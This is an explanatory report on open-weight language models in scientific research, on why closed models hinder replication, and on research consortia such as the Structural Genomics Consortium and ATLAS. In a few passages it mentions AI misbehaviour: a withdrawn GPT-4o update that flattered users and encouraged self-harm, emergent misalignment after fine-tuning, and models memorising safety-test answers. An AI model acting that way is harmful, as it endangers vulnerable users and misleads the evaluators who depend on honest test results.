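In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles, published up to June 2026, for the names of language models. Some of these names have other meanings ("Solar" usually refers to energy from the sun), and many articles mention ChatGPT only as background. Dunivin therefore trained classifiers to judge whether an ambiguous name referred to a model and whether the article's authors had used the model in their research. Another classifier removed statements disclosing that AI had helped write the paper.

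Another language model labelled the training examples, after Dunivin compared its labels with 150 made by hand for each task. The classifier for use matched the language model's labels 89% of the time, so the count contains some mistakes. The count covers about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin grouped the models into families, so that all versions of GPT count as one. Researchers who use several families are often comparing them and routinely include both open and closed models. Those who use only one have usually chosen it for a particular task, so their papers are better evidence of what people choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers (7,097 of 16,125) used an open-weight model, and 44.2% used GPT, down from 80.9% in 2023.

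Half of the open-weight choices were Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta's Llama models and those of the French company Mistral became less popular between 2025 and 2026. Dunivin estimated which kind of model researchers with and without links to China would choose in 2026, adjusting for differences between research fields.

| Kind of model | First or last author at a Chinese institution | No observed link to China |
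|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Closed (the remainder) | 47.9% | 72.3% |

Dunivin concludes that the growth comes largely from the arrival of good Chinese models that happen to be open-weight, not from a general turn towards open science. If researchers at Chinese institutions simply valued openness more, they should also choose other countries' open-weight models more often, and they don't. The data cannot separate the effects of price, performance, language and access.

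The affiliation data are also incomplete, with a country identified for 82% of the papers that used closed models but only 66% of those that used open-weight ones. Among papers with a known country, the open-weight share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. The 2026 figure is therefore lower than the share among all papers that year.

A study that used Qwen is equally easy to repeat whether the researchers chose the model for its price or on principle. Their motives do affect whether the trend will last, since researchers who chose Qwen for its price could return to closed models if those became cheaper.

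The count shows that researchers used a model, but not that anyone repeated their work or examined the model's internals. It omits research that companies don't publish. It also gives no figure for safety research, because Dunivin sorts papers into broad fields such as computer science, medicine and psychology. Safety researchers might use open weights more than other researchers do because they often need a model's internals, or they might use them less because they want to test the products that most people use.

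Researchers publish their own models less consistently. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines papers about large models trained on satellite images and finds that 39% released no weights. About half of those papers did release code, but anyone who wanted the model would have to try to retrain it. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) covers 146 papers on AI for programming, of which 65 shared code, 57 shared data and 15 shared weights. More than half shared none of these, although some may have had no new model to release. Each count covers a single field, and neither field is AI safety.

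### How a closed model can defeat replication

To repeat an experiment on a language model, a researcher needs the same model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why users of closed models often cannot get it.

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and they do not always announce it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Someone who reran an experiment a few months later could easily have got a different result and blamed the original researchers. Providers also retire old models, including both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so outsiders can no longer check any finding about them.

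Even when the model stays the same, a customer who tests it is also testing everything the provider has built around it, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and a calculator. If a closed model refuses a dangerous request, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter that the provider could remove the next day. They also don't know what data the model was trained on, so they cannot rule out that the data included the test questions.

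How much this matters depends on what the researcher is trying to establish, as Michaelov and colleagues set out:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Enough only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Enough only if the version stays fixed and researchers can separate the model from the software around it | Enough |
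| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models whenever they can, and suggest that reviewers reject papers that draw unjustified conclusions from closed ones. This seems too strict for some safety work. Researchers can learn little from testing an open-weight model about whether a popular closed product gives its users dangerous advice, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that people studying such harms should test the product itself. They also define closed models narrowly, as services that return only text, although some providers offer dated versions and limited output probabilities. Their paper is an argument about what could go wrong, and they do not count how many published results have failed for these reasons. One of them, Catherine Arnett,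 works at EleutherAI, which develops fully open models.

### A safety result that outsiders cannot rerun

One example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outside testers reported that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If one tester had sent the model 100 messages from an imaginary user in distress and five replies had encouraged self-harm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 2% to 11%.

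Nobody outside OpenAI can now send the model more messages to narrow that range, try the messages in another language, or check whether a proposed fix would have worked. The tester's saved transcripts would show that the model gave those five replies, which is reason enough to withdraw it. But a sceptic could not use them to check how often the model gave such replies, or whether the tester's wording had provoked them.

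OpenAI was right to withdraw the update, but a provider can protect the public and preserve the evidence by keeping withdrawn versions available to approved researchers. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that providers let users choose an exact version and promise to keep older ones available for a reasonable period. They know of no provider that offers all of this with assurances that researchers can trust.

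### What weights alone leave unrepeatable

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the same test on the same weights years later. The answers may still differ slightly, because they depend on the chips, the software and any quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Michaelov and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report these details, publish their code and, if possible, store a copy of the model in case the developer changes it or takes it down.

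Answering other questions requires more than the weights. Anyone can repeat the experiments in which fine-tuning open-weight models on bad advice caused emergent misalignment. But a researcher might suspect that the models' wider tendency to give harmful answers came from particular documents in the original training data, such as stories about malicious machines. To test this, they would have to remove those documents and train the model again, which is impossible without the data and the training code. Ideally, they would train it several times from different random starting points to check that any change was not due to chance.

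Researchers with enough computing power could do this with fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo. The results might not apply to a more capable model trained on different data.

Unknown training data can also make a misleading result look reliable. If the questions from a safety test were in the data, the model may have memorised the approved answers. Every laboratory that reruns the test on the same weights will then get the same high score, even if the model is unsafe.

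### Many people adapt models, but few build them

The weights are useful for scrutiny only if people work with them, and activity on Hugging Face has been very uneven. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) uses data collected in October 2023 on 348,181 models there. About 1% of the models accounted for 99% of the previous month's downloads, and 71% had no downloads. About 84% had no public discussion on their pages, so no one had publicly reported a fault there.

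Osborne and colleagues also looked at who had edited each model's files. Of roughly 100,000 developers, 89% had never worked on the same model as anybody else. However, edits on the site are a poor measure of collaboration, because most of the work on a model happens before anyone uploads it, and often on other sites. Even BLOOM, the model with the most editors, had only 18, although more than 1,000 people contributed to BigScience.

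The concentration of downloads could make safety checks easier. Only 86 models had more than a million downloads in the month, which Osborne and colleagues consider few enough to govern. A well-funded group of auditors could examine all of them, but it would still miss harmful models with few users, such as a copy altered to remove the safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues have newer and better data, covering every week from June 2020 to August 2025. They count each user at most once a day for each model. For many comparisons, they leave out models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

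The researchers found that participation had broadened. Companies' models fell from 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. But the market began to concentrate again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of the most recent year's downloads. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, which benefits if participation appears wide, though they also report the renewed concentration and the decline in data disclosure.

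Much of the wider participation consists of repackaging other developers' models. Three groups that mainly convert models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Their work helps small laboratories run models that would otherwise need expensive computers, but converting a model does not require looking for faults in it.

People also mostly download small models. In 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters but the median had 406 million, so a minority of users with powerful machines raised the average. Broad participation in open models is therefore weak evidence that many people scrutinise the most capable ones. Neither study counts the people who look for safety problems.

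### What researchers think people should publish

Surveys can show whether researchers would support more sharing. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

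The survey asked respondents for their "view toward publicly sharing" different parts of research, "such as at conferences, in academic journals, or online". Each person saw three parts, chosen at random from seven, and gave each a score from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A score of 3 meant that researchers "are encouraged to share", and a score of 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

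| Part of the research | Average score | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| General description of methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

Support was weakest for sharing what others most need to repeat an experiment. While 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought so about the trained model. With 143 answers, that 22% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The average answer was between encouraging release of the model and expecting it, so the other 78% were not all opposed.

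In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that has some chance of adverse impacts. They defined this as a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, that could lead to a decision not to publish parts of the work. About 59% of respondents agreed (39% somewhat and 20% strongly). People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support such reviews, but they did not want noticeably less sharing in general.

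About 80% of the people who replied to the survey worked in academia, compared with 68% of those who did not reply, and those who replied had fewer citations. Academics gain more from openness than companies do, so the survey may overstate support for it. However, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry respondents on sharing.

The answers also date from 2019, when researchers were still arguing about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how the question changed in 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers and somebody leaked them to the public within about a week. Proposals to ban releasing the weights of sufficiently powerful models then circulated widely. Someone who favoured sharing trained models in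 2019 may not have had such powerful models in mind.

A more recent survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), reports that 33% of respondents wanted conferences to publish the reviews of every submitted paper. Another 56% wanted them to publish the reviews of accepted papers and let authors decide for rejected ones. These answers do not update the 2019 results, because publishing a review carries none of the risks of publishing a capable model.

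Releasing rejected manuscripts could help other researchers learn from failed work, but only about 27% of survey respondents wanted conferences to release all of them. Although some are simply poor, others describe methods that did not work, and a safety researcher who never sees them may spend months on the same idea.

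## A consortium evaluated from outside: the Structural Genomics Consortium

Shared research saves other people time, but it is hard to fund when no single company would gain enough to cover the cost and anyone can use the published results for free. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) has dealt with this problem for more than twenty years by pooling money from drug companies, governments and charities. The money funds university scientists, who study human proteins and publish the results without patents.

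### Why a worthwhile study may find no buyer

Suppose, for illustration, that a study costs €10 million and its result is worth €3 million to each of eight firms. Together the firms would gain €24 million, so the study is worth doing, but no firm will pay €10 million for a result worth €3 million to it. If all eight split the cost equally, each pays €1.25 million and ends up €1.75 million better off. A ninth firm that reads the published result gains €3 million and pays nothing.

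The ninth firm is free-riding, and each of the other eight has a reason to do the same. If one drops out, the remaining seven pay 1.43 each and still gain, so the study continues and the firm that left gets a result worth 3 without paying. The study needs at least four payers, because three would have to pay 3.33 each, more than the result is worth to them. Every firm would therefore prefer that four others pay, and if they all wait for that, nobody does the study.

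Free-riders do not use up a consortium's results, so they harm the paying firms only if they compete with them or if too few firms remain willing to pay. Consortia can limit the harm from competition by sticking to pre-competitive research. They could also keep the results secret, but then nobody else could check them or build on them.

A consortium that wants to publish can seek outside money or give members something that outsiders don't get, and the SGC does both. If a government and a charity pay 6 of the 10, each of the eight firms owes only 0.5, and two firms are enough to keep the study going. A benefit reserved for members has to be worth more than the fee. If a say in the design raised the study's value to a member from 3 to 4.5, a member that paid 1.25 would gain 3.25, slightly more than the outsider's 3. Outside money helps here too, because it lowers the fee.

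### How the drug companies came to share protein structures

In *How did the SGC get formed?* (2013), Aled Edwards, the SGC's chief executive, traces the idea to 1999, when Rob Cooke of the drug company GlaxoWellcome asked people at other companies whether they should set up a consortium to study protein structures. Their model was the SNP Consortium, in which ten large companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, were mapping single-letter differences in human DNA. That consortium had a budget of about £30 million and set out to find 300,000 of these differences. It published 1.8 million in two years.

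The companies partnered with Wellcome in 2000. They agreed that the new body should be a charity and should put its structures in the public domain. The SGC started in 2003.

Most medicines work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. Aspirin, for instance, blocks a protein that produces signals for pain and swelling. If chemists know a protein's three-dimensional shape, they can design molecules to fit it. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, determining a new structure can cost as much as $1 million, and having one can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more.

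The SGC later also began making chemical probes, which are small molecules that bind to a chosen protein so that scientists can find out what happens when its activity changes. Structures and probes are research tools. A company still has to do years of its own work to turn what it learns from them into a medicine, so rivals can share the tools while competing to develop medicines.

### What members get for their money

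Membership costs about €5 million for a five-year phase. In return, a member can nominate proteins for study, work on joint probe projects, place its own scientists in SGC laboratories, and nominate scientific committee members and one board member. Nine drug companies, including Bayer, Pfizer and Takeda, were members in the 2020–2025 phase.

Companies also contribute in kind. The University of Oxford reported that four companies would provide resources worth more than £5.7 million, mainly in medicinal chemistry, for one four-year round. SCI's *Affordable drugs, faster* mentions access to companies' compound collections, screening facilities and laboratory tests, some of which universities would struggle to buy at any price.

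Edwards made the financial case for joining in an interview with SciBX (2014), saying that a company could get $1 of research by spending $1 internally, or $10 or more by spending it in the SGC and its network. But a ratio like this mostly reflects how many others are paying. In the illustration above, each firm pays 1.25 towards a study that still costs 10, so it gets research worth eight times its contribution. A company gains that much only if it wanted all of the research.

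Anyone can read the consortium's results, so a say in which proteins it studies is an important benefit of membership. The Structural Genomics Consortium's 2010 slides, *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, give the goal for that period as 1,000 structures of human proteins "selected by funders". An outsider might find the protein it cares about among them, or might wait years for it. Members can also study more proteins together than they could separately. NCUB's *GSK leads open access research partnership* reports that GSK, the successor to GlaxoWellcome, obtained data on a wider range of proteins than its own research would have allowed.

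A company's choice of proteins can reveal which medicines it hopes to develop. *Institutional and Organizational Factors for Enabling Data Access, Exchange and Use* (Welch, Louafi and colleagues, 2016), a comparison of six consortia carried out mainly at Arizona State University, explains that the SGC therefore acts as a go-between. The SGC asks the companies what they need, looks for common interests and then negotiates a research plan with the universities. It removes companies' names from the data they supply, lets university scientists see only the data relevant to a project, and presents combined figures at joint meetings.

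The SGC announces the general aims of each new project on its website, but its published policy does not require it to say which member wanted the project, so competitors can see what the scientists are studying without learning who asked for it.

Members may also learn things that never appear in a publication. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Impact* page claims that the organisations that helped create its probes have been the most successful at developing medicines from them, because they gained expertise and relationships. If so, this is a particularly useful remedy for free-riding, because outsiders cannot get that experience from published results. However, companies probably choose to work on probes for proteins they already want to pursue, so they would be more likely than outsiders to develop a medicine even if they learned nothing extra.

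### Patents, release dates and the host universities

The Structural Genomics Consortium's (SGC) *Open Science Policy* bars its scientists from applying for patents on the results of its projects or letting a collaborator restrict the use of those results in research. Scientists must apply the policy to all their research, whoever funds it, for as long as they hold an SGC post or receive SGC money. A scientist who wants an exception must ask the board. If the board refuses, the scientist can turn down the conflicting project or resign from the SGC.

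Member companies can still use the published structures and probes in their own laboratories and patent what they invent there, and so can companies that have never paid the SGC. The ban therefore protects the shared tools without taking away the reward for developing a medicine.

It also saves a lot of negotiation. Williams suspected that bargaining over licences had discouraged work on Celera's genes, and *Embedding a commitment to equitable global access* reports similar complaints that universities drag out negotiations and demand too much. By contrast, *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* reports that the SGC distributed tens of thousands of DNA clones and thousands of samples of its chemical inhibitors with hardly any transaction costs.

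Accounts conflict on when the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) releases its results. On its FAQ page, the SGC promises to publish them "immediately and without restriction". Welch and colleagues describe a 24-month embargo and list early access among the incentives for members. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of result or different periods. The SGC's policy, which the board last reviewed in June 2020, doesn't settle the matter, because it tells scientists to release data promptly after they disclose a result but sets no deadline for disclosing it.

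A two-year head start could by itself be worth €5 million to a drug company. If the SGC gives companies that head start, it depends less on openness than its reputation suggests, and it is far less open than the Human Genome Project, whose laboratories posted new sequences within 24 hours.

Universities employ the SGC's scientists and house its laboratories. In 2010 the SGC worked in Oxford, Toronto and Stockholm, and it later added sites in the United States, Brazil and Germany. Universities can't spend its grants on overheads, the building and administration costs they usually add to a research project, so they subsidise the work. They also give up any income they might have earned from patents on the work. They gain research money and close links with industry, but a university without spare funds may be unable to accept these terms.

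Each member company has a representative on the board. Two scientific committees and a group of outside scientific advisers support the board. Welch and colleagues found that the board made the strategic decisions centrally while the scientists at each site ran their own projects. In its 2010 slides, the Structural Genomics Consortium advised those setting up a partnership to agree on a clear mandate and "use top-down decision making".

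### What RAND Europe found

The fullest assessment of the SGC is RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, published in 2014. According to the report, the SGC itself commissioned the work from outside evaluators at RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, and the Institute on Governance in Canada.

*The Structural Genomics Consortium* (Morgan Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2014) summarises an evaluation of the consortium's role among public-private partnerships in drug discovery and the merits of its open model. The evaluators used several methods, including interviews, and sought the views of people with a stake in the consortium.

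*Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, a 2017 review that draws on the evaluation, puts the SGC's total output in 2013 at 1,195 protein structures, 17 chemical probes and related compounds, and 98 antibodies, which scientists use to detect particular proteins. Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009), in *SGC*, calculated that the consortium had contributed 20.5% of the new kinds of structure released in 2008 by the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for such data. Some of them worked for the SGC, but anyone can check the archive.

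Scientists do not necessarily use structures just because they are available. *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006) found that papers from traditional laboratories were cited significantly more often than those from large centres that determined structures in bulk. The result is early and does not concern the SGC specifically. It is also partly to be expected, since a traditional laboratory tends to pick a protein that people already find interesting, while a large centre may deliberately study neglected ones. But it does mean that the number of structures is a poor measure of their value.

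RAND Europe reported that people regarded the SGC's research as reliable and highly reproducible. This is evidence about the SGC's reputation; measuring reproducibility directly would require repeating a sample of the experiments. The opinion still deserves some weight, because a drug company that builds on a faulty structure or probe loses time and money and has good reason to complain.

Many investors told RAND Europe that they used the SGC to "de-risk" new areas of science. Most proteins turn out to be poor drug targets, and a company that investigates one alone bears the whole cost of finding this out. If the SGC publishes a probe for a protein, hundreds of academic laboratories can test what the protein does in different diseases, and the company can read their papers before it commits much money. The investors benefit from openness because outsiders use the results without paying. The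 illustration at the start omits this benefit, so it understates how useful free-riders can be.

Investors also valued the speed of the research, and a clear majority of interviewees welcomed the open access policy. The strengths they mentioned most often were scientific expertise and collaboration between universities and industry. RAND Europe concluded that the SGC was a viable model that appealed to investors.

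That conclusion is well supported, since several companies had paid for more than one phase. It is harder to tell how much of the SGC's success came from openness. No consortium with a similar budget, scientists and industrial partners had taken out patents, so the evaluators could not separate the effect of openness from that of good management or plentiful money. Investors were also likely to think well of a project they had chosen to fund. And ten years is a short time in drug development, so the evaluators could not tell whether patients had received better medicines or received them sooner.

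### Later evidence and the present state of funding

Little independent evidence has appeared since. *The economic impact of open science*, a 2025 literature review, found only two studies of the economic effects of sharing research methods openly. In one, Lee described an SGC project with GSK in which researchers designed a small molecule in 11 months and shared the results without restriction. He presented this as a considerable saving of time. But a single project, probably chosen because it went well, can't show how long the same work would have taken under a patent.

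The SGC's own figures have grown considerably, and its *Impact* page now lists more than 4,000 structures and more than 200 probes. The SGC has sent out over 50,000 probe samples, which scientists have used in more than 13,000 publications, and it says discoveries made with the probes have inspired over 85 clinical trials. The publications are good evidence that people use the probes. The link to the trials is harder to judge, because a company might have reached the same idea without the probe, and many medicines that enter trials fail.

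The SGC's research agenda has changed with almost every phase. It added chemical probes to its original work on structures, and for the fourth phase it developed packages of materials, tests and data to help other scientists start work on a protein linked to a disease. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* explains this change by saying that the promise of designing molecules efficiently from structures "remains largely unfulfilled". Fixed phases make such changes easier, because members can agree on a new programme before they fund the next phase.

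The end of a phase also gives funders a convenient time to leave. GSK and Novartis were among the funders in 2010, and Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery* reports that Eli Lilly joined with Pfizer in a later round. GSK, Novartis and Eli Lilly were not members in the 2020–2025 phase, although they could still use everything the SGC had published. Their absence doesn't prove they were free-riding, as companies often change their research priorities, and other companies had joined in the meantime.

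By June 2026 the Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) had laboratories in six countries and supported more than 250 scientists. It now leads Target 2035, an initiative to find molecules that act on most human proteins by 2035. The plan includes publishing large datasets on which molecules bind to which proteins, so that researchers can train AI models to predict new matches. The consortium says that no existing data are large or good enough for this.

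The Target 2035 projects receive money from the US National Institutes of Health, the Gates Foundation, the Michael J. Fox Foundation, public funders in Canada and Brazil, and the Innovative Health Initiative, a joint programme of the European Union and industry. The list of funders includes no individual drug companies, but it covers only these projects, so it does not show how many companies still pay the membership fee. With the 2020–2025 phase over, the SGC is inviting companies and foundations to join.

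The SGC also lets people contribute without paying a large fee. Scientists can send in a purified protein and let the SGC publish the results of testing it against many molecules. In exchange, they receive confirmed "hits", molecules that bind to their protein. Everyone gets the data, but the data concern a protein the contributor wants to study.

### Choices that any consortium has to make

The SGC's history suggests seven questions that the founders of any consortium have to answer. AI safety consortia have the added difficulty that some results may be dangerous to publish.

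| Question | Why the answer is difficult |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | High fees shut out small organisations, but if nobody has to pay, everyone may wait for someone else |
| Who sets the agenda? | Funders want results they can use, while researchers may see more promising problems |
| Who owns the results? | A patent can repay the owner's costs, but others must then negotiate for permission |
| When do results come out? | A delay rewards members or researchers and holds up everyone else |
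| Who gets the credit? | People who prepare data and materials may get none if only the authors of papers count |
| Who decides? | A seat for every member builds trust but slows decisions |
| Who may leave, and on what terms? | Easy exit makes it less risky to join but puts long projects in danger |

The answers affect each other. A consortium that publishes everything immediately can't reward funders with early access, so it may have to offer them more control over the agenda. One that relies on a few large fees can't easily ignore the companies that pay them. The Milken Institute's *consortia-pedia* (2013), a guide to medical research consortia, covers many of the same questions and adds how to measure impact. It is sensible to agree on the measures at the start, so that they aren't chosen to make the consortium look good.

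### How six consortia answered them

Welch and colleagues considered 26 organisations, interviewed the managers of ten and studied six in depth: the SGC and five others. They chose six that differed from each other, so their comparison shows the range of possible arrangements but not how common each one is. Two bodies concerned with conserving and sharing crop varieties funded the study, which partly explains the number of agricultural cases. The study describes the organisations as they were in 2016.

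| Consortium | What it provides | Who pays a fee | Who has most authority | Who sets the terms of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Protein structures and research compounds | Member companies | Members' representatives | The consortium |
| Open Science Grid | Spare computing power | Nobody | Technical experts | Each contributor |
| iPlant | Software and data storage for biologists | Nobody, though it was considering fees | Technical experts | Each contributor |
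| Global Alliance for Genomics and Health | Standards for sharing genetic and health data | Nobody | Members' representatives | Members, by negotiation |
| Integrated Breeding Platform | Software and training for crop breeders | Users in developed countries | Technical experts | Each contributor |
| International Rice Informatics Consortium | Data on rice genetics | Companies | Technical experts, with some representation of members | The consortium and each member, by negotiation |

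The SGC was the strictest about contributions. To take part in the research, a company had to pay the fee and supply a molecule to which it held the rights. The Global Alliance required neither, and under its membership agreement, members did not have to share any particular amount of data. The alliance was therefore easy to join, but it depended heavily on members volunteering time and resources. The rice consortium gave companies first access to some breeding materials in return for their fees, which is another way to reward companies that pay while keeping the data free.

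Who made a consortium's decisions tended to depend on its purpose. When a consortium mainly ran a technical service, as the Open Science Grid did, users cared whether it worked and were content to leave decisions to specialists. The SGC and the Global Alliance had to persuade organisations with different interests to cooperate, so they gave those organisations' representatives more power. Welch and colleagues warn that representation leads to time-consuming debate and compromise, but think it may make members more willing to carry out what they have agreed.

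Several of the consortia had to protect researchers' credit before they could get any data. A scientist who spends years collecting data may lose the chance to publish first if everyone can see it immediately. The rice consortium recommended the Toronto Agreement, under which researchers share data before publication but keep the right to publish the first analysis. Other consortia used embargoes, typically of 12 to 24 months.

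The Generation Challenge Program, which came before the Integrated Breeding Platform, held back the last 20% of each grant until researchers presented a plan for sharing their data, but money alone did not get them to share. Welch and colleagues judged that this kind of pressure works only if the funder also provides data storage, common standards, quality checks and some monitoring.

The programme also had a more basic problem, which was that it gave a share in decisions to scientists from many disciplines and countries, with very different resources. The leadership split, the partners couldn't agree on common goals, and they lost trust in the programme when it didn't deliver what they had expected. Its successor took on a much narrower job, with a board of five or six people. The SGC had avoided this problem by starting with a few companies that wanted much the same thing and admitting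 more only after its rules were working.

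## Case studies from particle physics, psychology and aviation

Some large, mixed groups have stayed together, unlike the Generation Challenge Program. Particle physicists have kept collaborations of 3,000 people going for decades because no single country wanted to pay for the equipment. Psychologists pooled their laboratories to find out how much of their field's published research was reliable. US airlines pool incident records to prevent crashes but publish very little of what they share.

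### How ATLAS divides its costs

ATLAS is a 44-metre-long, 7,000-tonne particle detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It records collisions between protons in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring-shaped accelerator. Wells (2022) explains in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* that CERN pays for its accelerators mainly from its member states' contributions, while the institutes that want to use a detector have to build it, mostly by supplying parts.

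ATLAS (2007) lists about 40 funding bodies, which together committed 469.4 million Swiss francs at 1995 prices. The United States committed the most, at 80.8 million (17%), while several countries committed only 0.1 million each. About 44% of the total went to common projects such as magnets and cooling equipment. The rest paid for other parts, which the members divided finely. For example, Japan agreed to supply 57% of the silicon sensors in the central section of one tracking system, the UK 25% and Norway 18%. The figures exclude the wages of the institutes' own staff, so the full cost was higher. In the 1998 plan, nobody had yet taken on some of the duller items, including three-quarters of the cost of a disk store for raw data.

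A separate agreement governs running costs. Under CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014), which covers one of the LHC detectors, each institute helps operate and repair the parts it supplied. The funders split common costs according to how many of their scientists hold a PhD and may sign the collaboration's papers. ATLAS uses the same rule, which gives institutes a financial reason not to list people who contribute little.

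The memorandum is "not legally binding". A funder can leave with 18 months' notice but must negotiate compensation. Members sometimes pay late. ATLAS (2008) reports that they owed about 2 million francs for 2007, when the detector cost 17.2 million to run, and that CERN let one of the accounts go overdrawn until the money arrived.

### Why an indivisible machine holds members together

In the earlier example of a drug-company consortium, a study could continue after one firm stopped paying, so every firm was tempted to stop. Members of a detector collaboration can less easily withhold their contribution and still benefit. Japan's KEK laboratory supplied one of the ATLAS magnets, and without it the detector would have been much less useful to everyone, including Japan. If an institute's part costs it 10 million francs and the finished detector is worth 30 million to it, the institute gains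 by delivering, provided it expects the others to deliver too.

The main LHC collaborations agreed in 2020 to start releasing data suitable for research to the public about five years after collecting them. An institute that wants to work on new data therefore has to join one of them and contribute.

The drawback is that one failure can hurt everybody. If 40 contributors each had a 98% chance of delivering an essential part, independently of the others, the chance that all of them delivered would be only 45%. If the others could make up for a failure nine times out of ten, the chance would rise to 92%. The collaborations therefore put a lot of effort into monitoring. Wells describes how independent experts compare progress with agreed milestones, while a board of funding agencies meets twice a year to examine the budget and discuss problems.

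Members also had to agree on a design without a central authority to impose one. More space for one component usually meant less for its neighbour. *The Emergence of Architecture* (Tuertscher, Garud and Nordberg, 2007) argues that groups settled such conflicts by justifying their claims to each other with evidence about the whole detector. The later *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* concludes that these arguments taught the groups enough about each other's work to coordinate. Nordberg worked at CERN, so the 2007 paper was partly an insider's study.

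The shared machine plausibly explains the group's stability, but nobody has tested this by comparing the group with a similar collaboration that lacks a shared machine. A presentation from the Glasgow Centre for Population Health (2010) lists the explanation as a hypothesis, along with trust based on shared values. Physicists also have little commercial reason to keep a new particle secret.

### Checking results and sharing credit

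The ATLAS collaboration tries to catch mistakes before anyone outside it sees a paper. *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. A team analyses the data and writes a draft, and an editorial board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing. The team then circulates the draft to the whole collaboration, discusses the comments at a meeting, and circulates it again. The chair of the publication committee and the spokesperson, who leads the collaboration, must both approve the paper before it goes to a journal for outside review.

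Papers that use ATLAS data list the whole collaboration in alphabetical order. ATLAS's *Joint ECFA-ApPEC-NuPECC Working Group Recognition of Individuals* (2020) defends this on the grounds that every result depends on people who built the detector, calibrated it and wrote its software. If only the final analysts were listed as authors, fewer people might take on the tedious work. For this reason, an internal group advised against letting small teams publish technical papers that use ATLAS's simulations under their own names.

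Under this arrangement, employers outside the field cannot tell what one of 3,000 authors did, and a paper may appear after a student's or junior researcher's contract has ended. ATLAS also admits that slow approval of unfamiliar methods may discourage innovation. It has responded with prizes, public software records and an internal database of members' roles.

The best-known result is the discovery of the Higgs boson, announced in July 2012 by the teams running ATLAS and a second LHC detector, CMS. Each team had met the field's standard for a discovery, a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Tuertscher and colleagues point out that two detectors at CERN met the same scientific requirements with completely different designs. A fault peculiar to one design was therefore unlikely to mislead both teams. However, in December 2015 both teams reported a weaker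 hint of another particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before it disappeared the following summer as more data came in.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN's record has made it a popular model for AI. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources". The think tank wants Europe to fund computing facilities large enough to train its own frontier models (models about as capable as the best available). It hopes these facilities and the freedom to choose research topics would attract talented staff.

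In November 2025, the Commission launched a more modest project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). RAISE is a virtual institute that will pool computing power, data, talent and research funding, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* reports that RAISE links existing sites and that its core is a €107 million series of grant calls. That sum is less than a quarter of what funders committed to ATLAS alone, even before allowing for inflation since 1995. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

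AI professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue that Europe needs one research centre with long-term public money and that distributed computing isn't enough. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their case.

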